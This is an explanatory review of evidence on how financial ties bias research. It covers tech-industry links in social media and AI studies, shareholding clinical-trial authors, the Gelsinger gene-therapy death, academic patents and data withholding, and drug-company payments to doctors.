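Technology companies have an advantage over drug companies and beef councils because they control much of the data that outside scientists need. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. To find the 1,210 authors' links to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, they searched publication records and the companies' grant announcements. A link counted if the author had worked for one of the companies, taken its funding or written papers with its employees within the period covered by the journal's disclosure policy (three to five years). They checked every funding and employment link by hand against other sources.

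They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Of the academics who edited these papers for the journals, 34% had ties.

The 49% figure counts ties broadly. The most common tie was having written a paper with a company's employee, which need not involve payment, and a tie to Google counted even when the paper was about Facebook. But the search also missed a lot of company funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the public records with editors' CVs, the records captured only 14% of the years in which the editors had company funding. The search could not detect consulting or share ownership at all.

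The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Industrial selection would produce this concentration, but so would companies simply preferring to work with the best-known scientists.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the papers' topics but not their findings. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how platforms' own structure shapes what spreads. In the other three topics, including mental health, they were about as common as in the field overall. A company might well prefer research that attributes a problem to its users' behaviour, but the data don't show whether researchers changed topic after taking money or companies funded them because of their topic.

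The evidence on AI research is thinner still. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) identified funders from the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. This is a lower bound, because authors may not name a funder and company employees may have no outside grant to acknowledge. Company-funded papers were more likely to be highly cited (12%, compared with 4% of papers with other funding), but Gnewuch and Ruas did not examine whether their conclusions differed. They also cite an earlier study in which 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had an author with financial ties to large technology companies.

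*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how choices in the analysis can affect a study's conclusions. In one study of whether Facebook improved well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. Studies of the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated with academics, used a stricter rule that corrected for the number of outcomes tested. They found that votes for Donald Trump were 2.6% lower among people who stopped using Facebook. The corrected probability of getting a result that large by chance was 7.6%, so the studies reported no significant effect, though the result would have met the 10% threshold used in the well-being study.

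Correcting for many outcomes is normal practice, and the stricter rule may well have been right for the election studies. But a company's researchers can follow an accepted standard in each study and still produce findings that together favour the company, if the standards tend to be looser for benefits than for harms. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate this risk and did not count how often independent researchers make similar choices.

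## Investigators who own shares in the company whose product they test

Researchers have studied clinical trial authors to learn how owning shares affects the shareholder, as distinct from how company funding affects the published evidence. Many of these authors work for the drug's maker and receive shares as part of their pay. Their position is the closest in medicine to that of an AI researcher who holds equity in the company whose models they assess.

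### Trials with a shareholder among the authors

The most direct evidence comes from *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017), which covers 509 randomised trials published in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* between January 2013 and September 2015. Each trial's main outcome was a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a patient had a heart attack. The two researchers called a trial favourable if the new treatment beat the control on that outcome by a statistically significant margin, and they judged this before looking at who had paid for the trial or what its authors had declared.

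In 81 of the trials, at least one author declared shares in the company that funded the work. Of these, 61 (75%) were favourable, compared with 172 of the other 428 (40%). After adjustment for the source of funding and other kinds of tie, the odds ratio was 3.53 (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 7.86). With a baseline of 40% for trials without a shareholder, this means about 70% of trials with one are favourable (52% to 84% across the interval).

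Grants, personal fees and employment by the company were also associated with favourable results before adjustment, but not significantly after it. Company funding itself had an adjusted odds ratio of 1.02, which is almost no difference.

| Funding | Trials | With a shareholding author | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit only | 244 | 0 | 93 (38%) |
| Mixed | 117 | 7 | 47 (40%) |
| Company only | 148 | 74 | 93 (63%) |

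Shareholding authors appear almost only in company-funded trials, so the result depends on comparing company-funded trials with and without a shareholding author. The published counts don't show how many of the 61 favourable trials with a shareholder fall in each row, but at most seven can be in the mixed row. That means at least 54 of the 74 company-funded trials with a shareholder were favourable (73%), and at most 39 of the 74 without one were (53%). The gap is at least 20 percentage points, so funding can't explain all of the original difference.

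Separating shares from employment is much harder. Of the 148 company-funded trials, 113 had an author who worked for the company. At least 39 of the 74 trials with a shareholder must therefore also have had an employee among the authors, and the number is probably higher, since companies often pay staff partly in shares. A regression can separate the two only by using trials that had one without the other. After adjustment, the odds ratio for employment was 0.79, but the confidence interval, 0.32 to 1.96, includes both a large reduction in the odds and a near doubling. So the study does not establish that shares matter and employment doesn't. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado also advise caution because the ties overlap so much.

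A trial also counted as having a shareholder if any author held shares, so trials with more authors were more likely to count. Elsolh, Sikka and Hotte, in *Abstracts of the 2024 Canadian Association of Medical Oncologists Annual Scientific Meeting*, counted 656 author entries on 25 cancer trials, or about 26 per trial. Trials with longer author lists also tend to be larger, and larger trials are better at detecting a real benefit. The regression did not adjust for the size of the trial, the disease or the strength of the comparison treatment. The data also don't show how much stock anyone held, or whether the shareholder had any say over the design or analysis.

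### Studies that count several kinds of tie

Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, avoided the problem of long author lists by considering only each trial's first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions. They took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013. As well as checking what these investigators had declared, they searched the investigators' other papers, Google, patent records and a database of payments to American doctors. They found ties for another 34 of the 397 investigators, all of whom had had the opportunity to declare them.

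Results were positive in 103 of the 132 trials (78%) where an investigator had a personal tie to the drug's maker, and in 33 of the 63 (52%) where none did. The odds ratio was 3.57 (1.7 to 7.7) after adjusting for company funding, and fell only to 3.37 (1.4 to 7.9) after also adjusting for the trial's size, phase, specialty, comparison treatment and several other features.

In *The ties that bind*, an editorial on the study, Lundh and Bero (2017) point out that earlier work on authors' ties had produced conflicting results, partly because authors with ties also tend to work on company-funded trials. Ahn and colleagues dealt with much of that objection through their adjustment, but they could not include unpublished trials, and nobody knows how common ties are among those.

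The study also provides little evidence about shares in particular, because only 41 of the 397 investigators held any, while 156 had consulting or advisory payments. Its result is hard to reconcile with that of Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, who found no association with fees after adjustment. Both results could be right if shareholders and employees account for most of the association in Ahn and colleagues' sample, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

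The association was stronger in psychiatry. *Industry Sponsorship and Financial Conflict of Interest in the Reporting of Clinical Trials in Psychiatry* (Perlis and colleagues, 2005) examined 162 randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials published in four journals between 2001 and 2003. It counted fees, shares and employment together as financial ties. The odds of a positive result were 4.9 times as high when an author had a tie (1.9 to 12.7). The odds ratio was 8.4 (2.6 to 27.3) among company-funded trials, and the study found no association among the rest. If half of the trials without a tie were positive, an odds ratio of 4.9 would mean that 83% of the trials with one were.

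Perlis and colleagues offer some innocent explanations. Senior investigators may design better trials and also receive more offers of consulting work. As with sponsorship, companies may have picked the more promising drugs. Trial size probably matters too. In the full set of 397 trials from which the 162 came, those with a conflicted author had a median of 69 patients on the drug, compared with 22 in the others. A drug with a modest real benefit is much more likely to beat placebo in a larger trial, and the odds ratio of 4.9 isn't adjusted for trial size.

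### The cardiology trials

A 2013 study of 550 cardiovascular trials by Ashish Aneja and colleagues found almost no difference in results between trials with and without a conflicted author. Cardiovascular News' *Self-declared financial conflicts of interest do not seem to affect results* describes the method. Aneja and colleagues used the same three journals as Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, but covered trials from 2000 to 2008. They counted an author as conflicted if the author declared shares, employment, consulting or membership of a speakers' bureau (a company's list of paid lecturers). Of the 281 trials with a conflicted author, 60.5% had a significantly beneficial result, compared with 59.5% of the other 269. Adjusting for funding and other features of the trials did not change the finding, and results were similar for each type of tie, including shares.

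These figures give an odds ratio of 1.04, with an interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. This estimate is much more precise than the others, so chance is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggest that authors used to under-report their shares. Journals adopted a standard disclosure form only in 2009, after the period that Aneja and colleagues covered. Michael Farkouh, who co-wrote the cardiology study, told Cardiovascular News that his team could only work with what authors report.

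But under-reporting could hide a large effect only if authors who hid their ties got much better results than authors who declared them. Suppose half of the trials with no declared conflict really had one, and that these succeeded as often as the trials with declared conflicts, 60.5% of the time. The trials that truly had no conflict must then have succeeded 58.5% of the time to bring the group's average to the observed 59.5%. The real gap would be two percentage points instead of one.

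The association may depend on the medical specialty. Large heart trials often count deaths and heart attacks, which leave less room for judgment than a doctor's rating of a patient's mood. That would fit the strong association in psychiatry, but it fits less well with Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado's result, because many of their trials also counted such events. A review of 178 hand surgery trials, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found no relationship between conflicts and favourable results either. Estimates for personal ties therefore range from no effect to a large one, and no single study of shares is strong enough to show which is right.

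### Shares as a sign of confidence

Trials run by investigators who own shares in the drug's maker may succeed more often simply because those investigators invest in good drugs. An investigator who has seen a drug work in small early studies has reason both to want shares in its maker and to expect the large trial to succeed.

If investigators more often hold shares in the makers of good drugs, the observed gap could appear without any bias. Suppose there are 200 company-funded trials, half of good drugs and half of poor ones. Trials of good drugs succeed 80% of the time and trials of poor drugs 40%. Investigators hold shares in the makers of 75 of the good drugs and 25 of the poor ones. The 100 trials with shareholders then produce 60 + 10 = 70 successes, and the 100 without produce 20 + 30 = 50. That 20-point gap equals the smallest one consistent with Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado's counts,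 although everyone in the example ran an honest trial.

The explanation that investigators own shares because they are confident in the product works best for people who choose their shares. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado note that companies commonly use shares to attract and keep employees. Someone at a large company may get the same shares whichever of its drugs they work on, so owning them is weak evidence of confidence in any one drug. The incentive to be biased is also weaker, because a single trial usually has less effect on a large company's share price. At a small company with one product, owning shares is stronger evidence of the investigator's confidence and also gives them a stronger reason to be biased. Comparing large and small companies therefore would not separate the effect of confidence from the effect of bias.

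Comparing trials of the same drug would better show whether owning shares biases investigators' work or investigators simply invest in good drugs. Oostrom made this comparison for sponsorship, and it could also be made for share ownership. If investigators simply invest in good drugs, those drugs should do about as well when people without shares test them, whereas if shares bias the work, the drugs' lead should shrink. The method would need enough trials of each drug by both kinds of investigator, including unpublished trials.

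It would also help to know how and when each investigator got the shares. When one drug company buys another, the buyer's employees acquire a stake in drugs they never chose to back. If trials of those drugs became more favourable once the buyer's employees took them over, confidence in the drugs would be a less likely explanation, although the new owner might also have run the trials differently. It would also be useful to compare outcomes that require judgment, such as symptom ratings, with outcomes that don't, such as deaths. Bias should affect the ratings more, whereas a better drug might improve both.

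*Reporting conflicts of interest in randomised trials of patient blood management interventions* offers partial evidence. It compares trials of similar methods for avoiding blood transfusions during major surgery, according to whether their authors declared a conflict of interest. Across 312 trials, the methods reduced transfusions whether or not the authors had declared one, so conflicted authors are not the only source of the apparent benefit. Those authors could still have exaggerated it, and the reviewers counted every kind of conflict, not just shares.

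### The Gelsinger trial

Statistics can't show how a particular investigator's shares affected their decisions, and in one well-documented case this was hard to establish even after an investigation.

Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999, aged 18, in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of OTC deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver can't properly clear ammonia from the body. The researchers were testing the safety of a modified virus that carried a working copy of the faulty gene into the liver. Gelsinger was the 18th participant and died four days after receiving the highest dose.

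James Wilson, the trial's sponsor, directed the university's gene-therapy institute. Steinbrook reports in *The Gelsinger Case* that Wilson had helped found Genovo, a company with the rights to market his discoveries. Wilson and his immediate family owned 30% of Genovo, and the university owned 3.2%. Genovo also gave the institute more than $4 million a year. In *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*, the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson (2010) found that internal university documents implicitly valued James Wilson's stake at $28.5 million to $33 million when the university approved the arrangement. In August 2000 another company agreed to buy Genovo for stock, and James Wilson's portion was then worth about $13.5 million. The stock later fell sharply, and he maintains that he made much less.

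The university had reviewed the conflict in 1995. Its committee asked how Wilson could avoid being influenced when he had a financial interest in the outcome of his own research. It let him keep the shares but removed their voting rights, and it barred him from Genovo's scientific advisory board. These conditions reduced his control over the company, but he still stood to gain if the treatment succeeded. The consent form disclosed that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in a successful outcome, but it did not give the amounts.

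After the death, inspections and press reports revealed serious failings. Gelsinger's liver was not working well enough on the day of the infusion for him to qualify for the trial. Earlier participants had suffered liver reactions severe enough that the study should have been paused, but the researchers did not immediately notify the FDA. They were also slow to report that monkeys had died in tests of much higher doses, and the consent form Gelsinger signed did not mention those deaths.

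These errors all helped the trial to continue, as one would expect if the stake had influenced the researchers. But Wilson denied that the prospect of financial gain affected any clinical decision, and Steinbrook concludes that there is no evidence linking the financial interests to the death. According to the university, Wilson played no part in recruiting or treating patients, though he was closely involved in the trial's design, changes to its protocol and the analysis of its results. The researchers may also have taken too many risks because they were eager to find a treatment. Failure to report problems was also common in the field. When US agencies reminded gene-therapy researchers of their duty to report, the National Institutes of Health soon received nearly 700 reports of serious adverse events from other trials, though some of those researchers may have had financial stakes too.

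No court decided the matter. The family settled its lawsuit, and University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005) reports that the US government settled its case too. In the government settlement, the university and a children's hospital in Washington each paid a little over $500,000, and Wilson and two colleagues accepted restrictions on their clinical research. None of them admitted the government's allegations. Fretwell Wilson thinks there will probably never be proof of influence in such cases unless the researcher confesses. She adds that the decisions might have been the same if Wilson had sold his shares.

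The case is also a poor guide to how often shares lead to harm, because it became famous only after a patient died. Nobody investigated trials in which investigators held similar stakes and no patients were harmed.

In 2022 a start-up that Wilson had co-founded raised $65 million to test a new treatment for the same disease, this time in babies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). His return to the disease after more than two decades suggests that he believed gene therapy could treat it. That belief could have led him to take shares in Genovo and to underrate the risks of the earlier trial, even if the shares did not influence him.

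## Academic scientists with patents and companies of their own

Many academics have a financial stake like the one James Wilson had in Genovo, though usually a much smaller one. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities can license discoveries that their scientists make with federal money, and most share the royalties with the inventor. *Where Excludability Matters* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2007) reports a 2004 survey of biomedical researchers at American universities, hospitals, and government and non-profit laboratories. Just over 40% had applied for a patent, 18% had received licence income and 8% had a start-up based on their invention. Only about 5% had earned more than $50,000 from licences in total.

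Ownership could bias a scientist's conclusions, and it could also give the scientist a reason to withhold data and materials that a rival might use. The Gelsinger trial involved both kinds of decision, because the researchers had to decide whether the infusion should go ahead and when to tell the regulator that monkeys had died.

### Refused requests for data and materials

Blumenthal (1997) surveyed life scientists at American universities and concluded that withholding results was not widespread but was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial scientists. About a fifth had delayed a publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, in some cases to allow time to apply for a patent. Over the same period, 9% had refused to share results or materials with other university scientists, according to slides by Krimsky (2018).

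Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists about requests connected with published research. According to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 47% of the geneticists who had asked colleagues for extra information, data or materials had been refused at least once in three years. MIT Technology Review reported that 73% in the same survey said withholding was slowing progress in their field.

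The 47% is a share of people. Colleagues refused a much smaller share of requests, about 10%. The two figures are compatible because a geneticist who makes six requests, each with a 10% chance of refusal, has a 47% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.9⁶).

Refusals may have become more common since then. Walsh and colleagues estimated that 18% of genomics researchers' requests went unmet in 2003 and 2004, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. In the wider survey, about one project ended each year for every ten researchers because another academic had not supplied a material.

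Scientists report being refused materials more often than they report refusing them. Academics in the survey said that 18% of their requests to other academics had failed, but that they had failed to meet only 6% of the requests they received. Some of the gap may come from unanswered requests, which the person asking would remember better. Junior scientists report a similar gap. In *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows, 23.0% had asked for something related to published research and been turned down, while 7.9% had turned somebody else down.

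These figures don't show that commercial interests cause the refusals. Productive scientists receive more requests and have less time to meet them, and they may also be more likely to hold patents. Walsh and colleagues therefore used a regression to compare scientists with similar workloads and publication records. Each additional laboratory competing to publish first was associated with 8% more refusals, and each additional request per $100,000 of laboratory budget with 4% more. Scientists with some business activity, such as licence income or a start-up, refused only about 1% more requests than those without, although the difference was statistically significant. Industry funding of the laboratory was not clearly associated with refusals.

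So the wish to publish first seems to explain more of the withholding than money does. But the regression used a yes-or-no variable for business activity, so it can't show how a founder with a large holding behaves. A later survey by Blumenthal and colleagues covered more than 1,800 life scientists. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that 44% of the geneticists and 32% of the others said they had withheld data. Those who had withheld data were more likely to have industry ties beyond research funding, which again suggests that personal ties matter more than grants.

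Suppliers can also attach conditions to the materials they share. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, 42% of requests led to a formal transfer agreement, and 30% of those agreements restricted what the recipient could publish, rising to 70% for drugs. Some of these restrictions may only have delayed publication, but they give a drug's owner some control over what independent scientists report about it.

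### Citations before and after a patent

Patents can hold back other scientists even when the owner has published everything. The best-known example is the Oncomouse, which Harvard researchers engineered to develop cancer. They described it in a journal in 1984, and Harvard received a patent in 1988. DuPont, which held the licence, then demanded rights over later discoveries made with the mouse and asked to review publications on research that used it.

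Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, used citations to test whether patents discourage follow-up research. They took all 340 research articles that *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999 and found that 169 described something that had received a US patent by October 2003. The patent came 37.5 months after the article on average, so other scientists could typically build on the finding for about three years before a patent was in force. If patents discourage follow-up research, citations to the article should drop once the patent is granted.

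Citations to any article rise and then fall as it ages, so simply comparing citations before and after a patent would be misleading. Murray and Stern compared citations to each patented article with its own earlier citations, and used the unpatented articles to estimate the normal pattern for its age. The unpatented articles were a reasonable comparison, since a patent lawyer who examined 34 of them thought 27 described something clearly patentable.

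Citations fell by 9% to 17% after the patent grant, depending on the method. The average article received about nine citations a year, so it lost roughly one a year. The result was similar when Murray and Stern left out the unpatented articles and relied only on differences in how long patents took to be granted. The decline also appeared to grow over time. By the fourth year after the grant, citations were more than 25% below their pre-grant average, though the estimates for single years are imprecise.

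The decline was concentrated in articles without any company author. One explanation is that scientists expect companies to patent their discoveries but are surprised when universities do, so a company's patent changes little. Patents on research tools had no larger effect than other patents, which fits the theory less well because research tools are what other laboratories need most.

Anybody could read the patented articles throughout, so the scientists had not hidden anything. The drop in citations measures how much less other people used the work, not whether the owners' conclusions were right. Patents may also encourage research by the owner. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024), in *When does patent protection spur cumulative research within firms?*, found that companies did less follow-up research on their own discoveries when patent protection weakened.

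### Why few scientists notice patents

Scientists rarely report that patents hinder their research. In a survey by Walsh and colleagues, 32 of the 381 academics who answered the relevant question believed that they had used knowledge covered by somebody else's patent in the previous two years. Four of them changed their approach because they had difficulty getting permission, and five lost more than a month. None abandoned a line of research, and 22 of the 23 who answered a question about fees had paid nothing. The results were similar in an extra sample of 93 academics who worked on three heavily patented proteins.

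One reason is that only 5% of academics regularly checked whether a patent covered something they used. Eight percent had stopped work for more than a month while negotiating terms for materials, compared with 1% who lost that long to a patent. Cohen and Walsh conclude that owners exclude academic rivals mostly through secrecy or by withholding materials, and seldom through patents.

It is hard to see how a patent could reduce citations by 9% to 17% if hardly anybody knows it exists. Walsh and colleagues regard their results as broadly consistent with the citation evidence, because some respondents weighed patents when choosing projects. About 7% said that the number of patents on what they would need was an important consideration, and 3% had dropped an idea partly because of patents. A scientist who avoids a topic at that stage never starts a project that a patent could stop. Patents could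 also reduce citations if owners share patented materials less readily, but Walsh and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates between requests for patented materials and other requests. The survey's 40% response rate leaves some room for error.

### What patent holders publish

Patent holders generally publish more than their colleagues, but they also did so before their first patent. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore mostly reflect which scientists go on to patent, rather than any effect of owning a patent, which might reduce publishing if it made scientists secretive or distracted.

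Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2006), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction*, tried to remove the effect of selection into patenting. They followed 3,862 academic life scientists between 1968 and 1999 and estimated how likely each was to patent, given their earlier publications and how close their work was to patentable topics. They then gave extra weight to scientists who patented when the estimate made it unlikely, or who didn't when the estimate made it likely.

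Suppose 80 of 100 highly productive scientists patent, and 20 of 100 less productive ones do. Each patent holder in the productive group gets a weight of 1.25 and each in the other group a weight of 5, so the two groups count equally among patent holders. Weighting the scientists without patents by the same method makes them comparable to the patent holders in earlier productivity. The weights can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as a promising result that a scientist has not yet published.

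After this correction, scientists who patented later published more, and their papers were about as good as other scientists'. Their topics shifted moderately. They wrote more papers with company researchers, published more in journals where company researchers publish, and used more title words typical of patented research. Azoulay and colleagues think industry contacts explain much of this, because a patent introduces an academic to companies that bring new questions, money and equipment.

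Later studies also linked commercial work to more publishing. Stanford Report's *Technology licensing boosts academic productivity at Stanford* (2025) describes a study by the economist Kate Reinmuth of about 2,700 Stanford inventors. Those who licensed the first invention they disclosed to the university published about 0.6 more papers in the fifth year afterwards, a 26% rise on their annual average. Reinmuth did the study with the university's licensing office, which benefits if licensing is found to help research. Companies may also prefer to license from laboratories that are already becoming more productive, though Reinmuth tried to account for inventor quality.

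Labcompare's *Researchers who Publish and Patent are Most Novel, Most Cited* describes a Berkeley study of nearly 700,000 people who had both published and patented since 1976. The study found that their work was more novel and more highly cited than that of people who only published or only patented. Among scientists in the same field and university, those who patented in their first five years received 25% more citations over their careers, even if they had published one paper fewer in those years.

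Most of this evidence comes from biomedicine. In *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited*, Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari (2025) review 37 studies of how university research reaches the market and warn against applying biomedical findings to other sectors. A drug is a single product with strong patent protection. Patents are weaker in software, where knowledge spreads more through job changes and open-source code.

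### Owners judging their own inventions

Publication counts, citations and topics don't show whether inventors overrate their inventions. A mistaken paper can be novel and widely cited, and a founder can publish often while consistently underrating the product's flaws. The studies of patenting academics therefore provide almost no direct evidence on how ownership affects conclusions. The closest evidence comes from studies of trial investigators who held shares, but it is mixed, and most of those investigators were testing a company's drug, not their own discovery.

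Inventors are also hard to study because they would want ideas they had spent years on to work even if they had no money at stake. Comparing them with outsiders would measure the effects of that attachment and the financial stake together. A better test would compare how often other laboratories could reproduce findings by inventors who patented and by inventors who could have patented but did not. The *Nature Biotechnology* articles would suit this test, since about half led to patents and most of the others seem to have been patentable.

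Such a test would also have to account for withholding, because laboratories can't easily repeat work when the inventor refuses to supply the materials. Campbell and colleagues found that withholding in genetics made it harder to confirm published results. Withholding can bias what other people believe even when the inventor's own judgment is sound.

Suppose 100 scientists each publish a paper claiming that their invention works. All of them judge their data as an expert with no financial stake would, but 20 of the claims are wrong by bad luck. Another laboratory asks each scientist for the materials, which would let it detect a wrong claim. If every scientist shares, the other laboratories find all 20 errors. If 18% refuse, whether to protect a patent or only to save time, about four errors survive on average. These errors make the inventions look better than they are, so the published record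 favours the owners even though none of them was biased. Discounting the owners' opinions would not reveal which claims are wrong. Other scientists need the materials to find out, just as readers of drug trials need the unpublished trials.

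## Small gifts and large stakes in medicine

The studies of trial investigators and academic inventors mostly recorded whether somebody had a financial stake, not how large it was, so they can't show whether bias grows in proportion to the money. That makes it hard to extrapolate from the small payments researchers usually study to the fortunes some experts hold. The best evidence on this comes from practising doctors, because drug companies give them anything from a sandwich to thousands of dollars in fees, and some surgeons own companies that sell the implants they use.

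The evidence on payments comes from two sets of American records. Since August 2013, drug companies have had to report their payments to doctors, including free meals, to a public database called Open Payments. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, records what each doctor prescribes to its patients.

### What a free lunch does to prescribing

*Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2020) matched records of drug firms' payments to physicians with records of what those physicians prescribed, covering 574 drugs from 2013 to 2015. More than 95% of the payments were for food, worth $16 on average. The rest, such as consulting fees and travel, averaged $1,239.

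Drug companies track what doctors prescribe and choose whom to visit accordingly. Doctors who later received a payment for a drug were already generating 9% more spending than doctors who never received one, and a simple comparison of the two groups would count that 9% as an effect of the payment. Carey, Lieber and Miller therefore followed each doctor before and after the first payment for a drug, and used doctors who received nothing for it to measure the general trend.

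Prescribing in the two groups followed parallel trends for a year before the payment and diverged in the month it arrived. If companies had simply been visiting doctors whose interest in the drug was already growing, the groups would probably have diverged earlier.

Over the following year, the number of patients on the drug was 1.8% higher and spending on it was 7.6% higher. Spending rose more because the effect was concentrated among expensive drugs. The number of patients returned to its earlier level after about nine months. These figures reflect more than one lunch, since doctors received an average of 2.8 payments for the drug in the first year, including the initial one.

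When Carey, Lieber and Miller looked only at payments of $20 or less, the results were almost the same. Spending rose by $11 a month in the first six months and $22 a month in the rest of the year, compared with $12 and $23 for all payments. So a payment doesn't have to be large to have an effect. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether large payments do more, because about 80% of all payments were under $20 and the two samples contain mostly the same people.

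A meal usually comes with a sales representative who talks about the drug, and that conversation, rather than the money, may be what changes prescribing. Carey, Lieber and Miller estimate that a visit costs about $213, of which the meal or other payment is only $18. They measured the effect of the whole visit, and some of that effect could come from what the doctor learned.

### Whether patients gained

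If the visits taught doctors something useful, their patients should have received better treatment. Carey, Lieber and Miller tested this with drugs for cholesterol, high blood pressure and psychosis, using published trials to rate how well each drug worked. The average effectiveness of the drugs doctors prescribed did not change after a payment, and the estimates rule out even a very small fall. When five major drugs lost their patents, doctors who had received payments for the branded version moved patients to the cheaper generic as fast as other doctors did. So the payments raised costs without clearly improving or worsening the choice of drug, though some patients may have done better on a different one.

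Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, studied cancer drugs that doctors give to patients, where survival makes the outcome easier to judge. The sample covered more than 20,000 doctors and 99 drugs. Meals made up 97% of the payments from drug companies, and 90% of payments were worth less than $35. Spending on a drug rose by 4% in the year after a payment. The increase began in the month of the payment and faded within the year. The doctors already had a financial reason to choose expensive drugs, because Medicare paid them 104.3% of a drug's average sales price regardless of what they had paid for it.

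Carey, Daly and Li found that patients did not live longer, and their estimates rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than 0.74 percentage points, on an average of about 18%. Doctors also began treating patients who were already less likely to die, which should have lowered the death rate even if the extra drugs did nothing. Some benefit could still appear after the two years the study could follow, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors were mainly learning about better treatments.

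### Larger payments for pain drugs

Most of the research on payment size concerns opioid painkillers. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten American studies of pain prescribing. Eight of them compared different levels of payment or marketing, and all eight found larger effects at higher levels. In one, by Hollander and colleagues, the odds that a primary care doctor would be in a higher category of opioid prescribing were about 1.6 times as high after gifts of $1 to $19, and 3.4 times as high after gifts of $100 or more.

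The most detailed figures come from a study by Zezza and Bachhuber, which compared doctors' prescribing before and after they received opioid-related payments with that of similar doctors who received none. The study divided the recipients into four payment tiers. The two right-hand columns below show the extra prescribing divided by the money received. These are ranges because the review gives only the limits of each tier, not the average payment within it.

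| Payments received | Extra daily doses | Extra spending on opioids | Extra doses per dollar received | Extra spending per dollar received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $45 | 649 | $902 | at least 14 | at least $20 |
| $45 to $91 | 905 | $2,090 | 10 to 20 | $23 to $46 |
| $91 to $327 | 2,317 | $8,796 | 7 to 25 | $27 to $97 |
| $327 or more | 7,789 | $52,307 | at most 24 | at most $160 |

Doctors in the top tier added 12 times as many doses as those in the bottom tier. If their average payment was above about $540, they added fewer doses per dollar received than the bottom tier. That seems likely, since the tier has no upper limit and one consulting fee can exceed $540. It is less clear whether they added less opioid spending per dollar received. Because they also moved to much more expensive opioids, their average payment would have to be above about $2,600 for spending per dollar to fall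 below the bottom tier's minimum.

These figures probably overstate the effect of large payments, because companies pay the heaviest prescribers the most. Suppose one doctor prescribes 5,000 doses a year and receives a $20 lunch, while another prescribes 50,000 and receives $1,000 for a talk. If both then prescribe 10% more, the first adds 500 doses and the second 5,000. The larger payment appears to have ten times the effect, although both doctors increased their prescribing by the same percentage. Zezza and Bachhuber matched recipients with doctors whose earlier prescribing was similar, which accounts for different starting levels, but the same percentage increase still adds more doses for a heavy prescriber. Gharbia and colleagues judged that uncontrolled differences between doctors could have affected all ten studies.

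### How much of the association is targeting

Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues studied four situations in which using a cancer drug was either against guidelines or no better than using a cheaper alternative (*Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, 2023). They checked whether the patient's oncologist had received money from the drug's maker in the previous year. The typical total was between $60 and $156.

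The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often patients received the drug when their oncologist had been paid. The simple comparison is between patients of paid and unpaid oncologists, adjusted for patient characteristics and year. The other analysis compares patients of the same oncologist in periods with and without a recent payment.

| Drug | Simple comparison | Same oncologist |
|---|---|---|
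| Denosumab, a bone drug, for prostate cancer that still responds to hormone treatment | 17.5 | 7.4 (2.5 to 12.2) |
| Nab-paclitaxel, instead of the cheaper paclitaxel | 7.6 | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.5) |
| Drugs that raise white blood cell counts, for patients at low risk of infection | 5.8 | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) |
| A branded drug, instead of a generic or near-copy | −4.6 | 1.2 (−6.0 to 8.5) |

In the first three rows, between 58% and 93% of the association disappears when each oncologist is compared with themselves. In the fourth row, paid oncologists seemed to use fewer branded drugs, but this difference also disappears. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that large academic hospitals both attract more payments and switch to generics sooner.

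The same-oncologist figures may be too low because the method measures the effect of a recent payment and misses most of the influence built up over a long relationship. If ten years of company dinners have led an oncologist to use the company's drug for every patient, one more dinner can't increase that use, so the analysis finds no effect. The denosumab figure also relies on few doctors, since half of the oncologists had only one patient in the sample and can't be compared with themselves.

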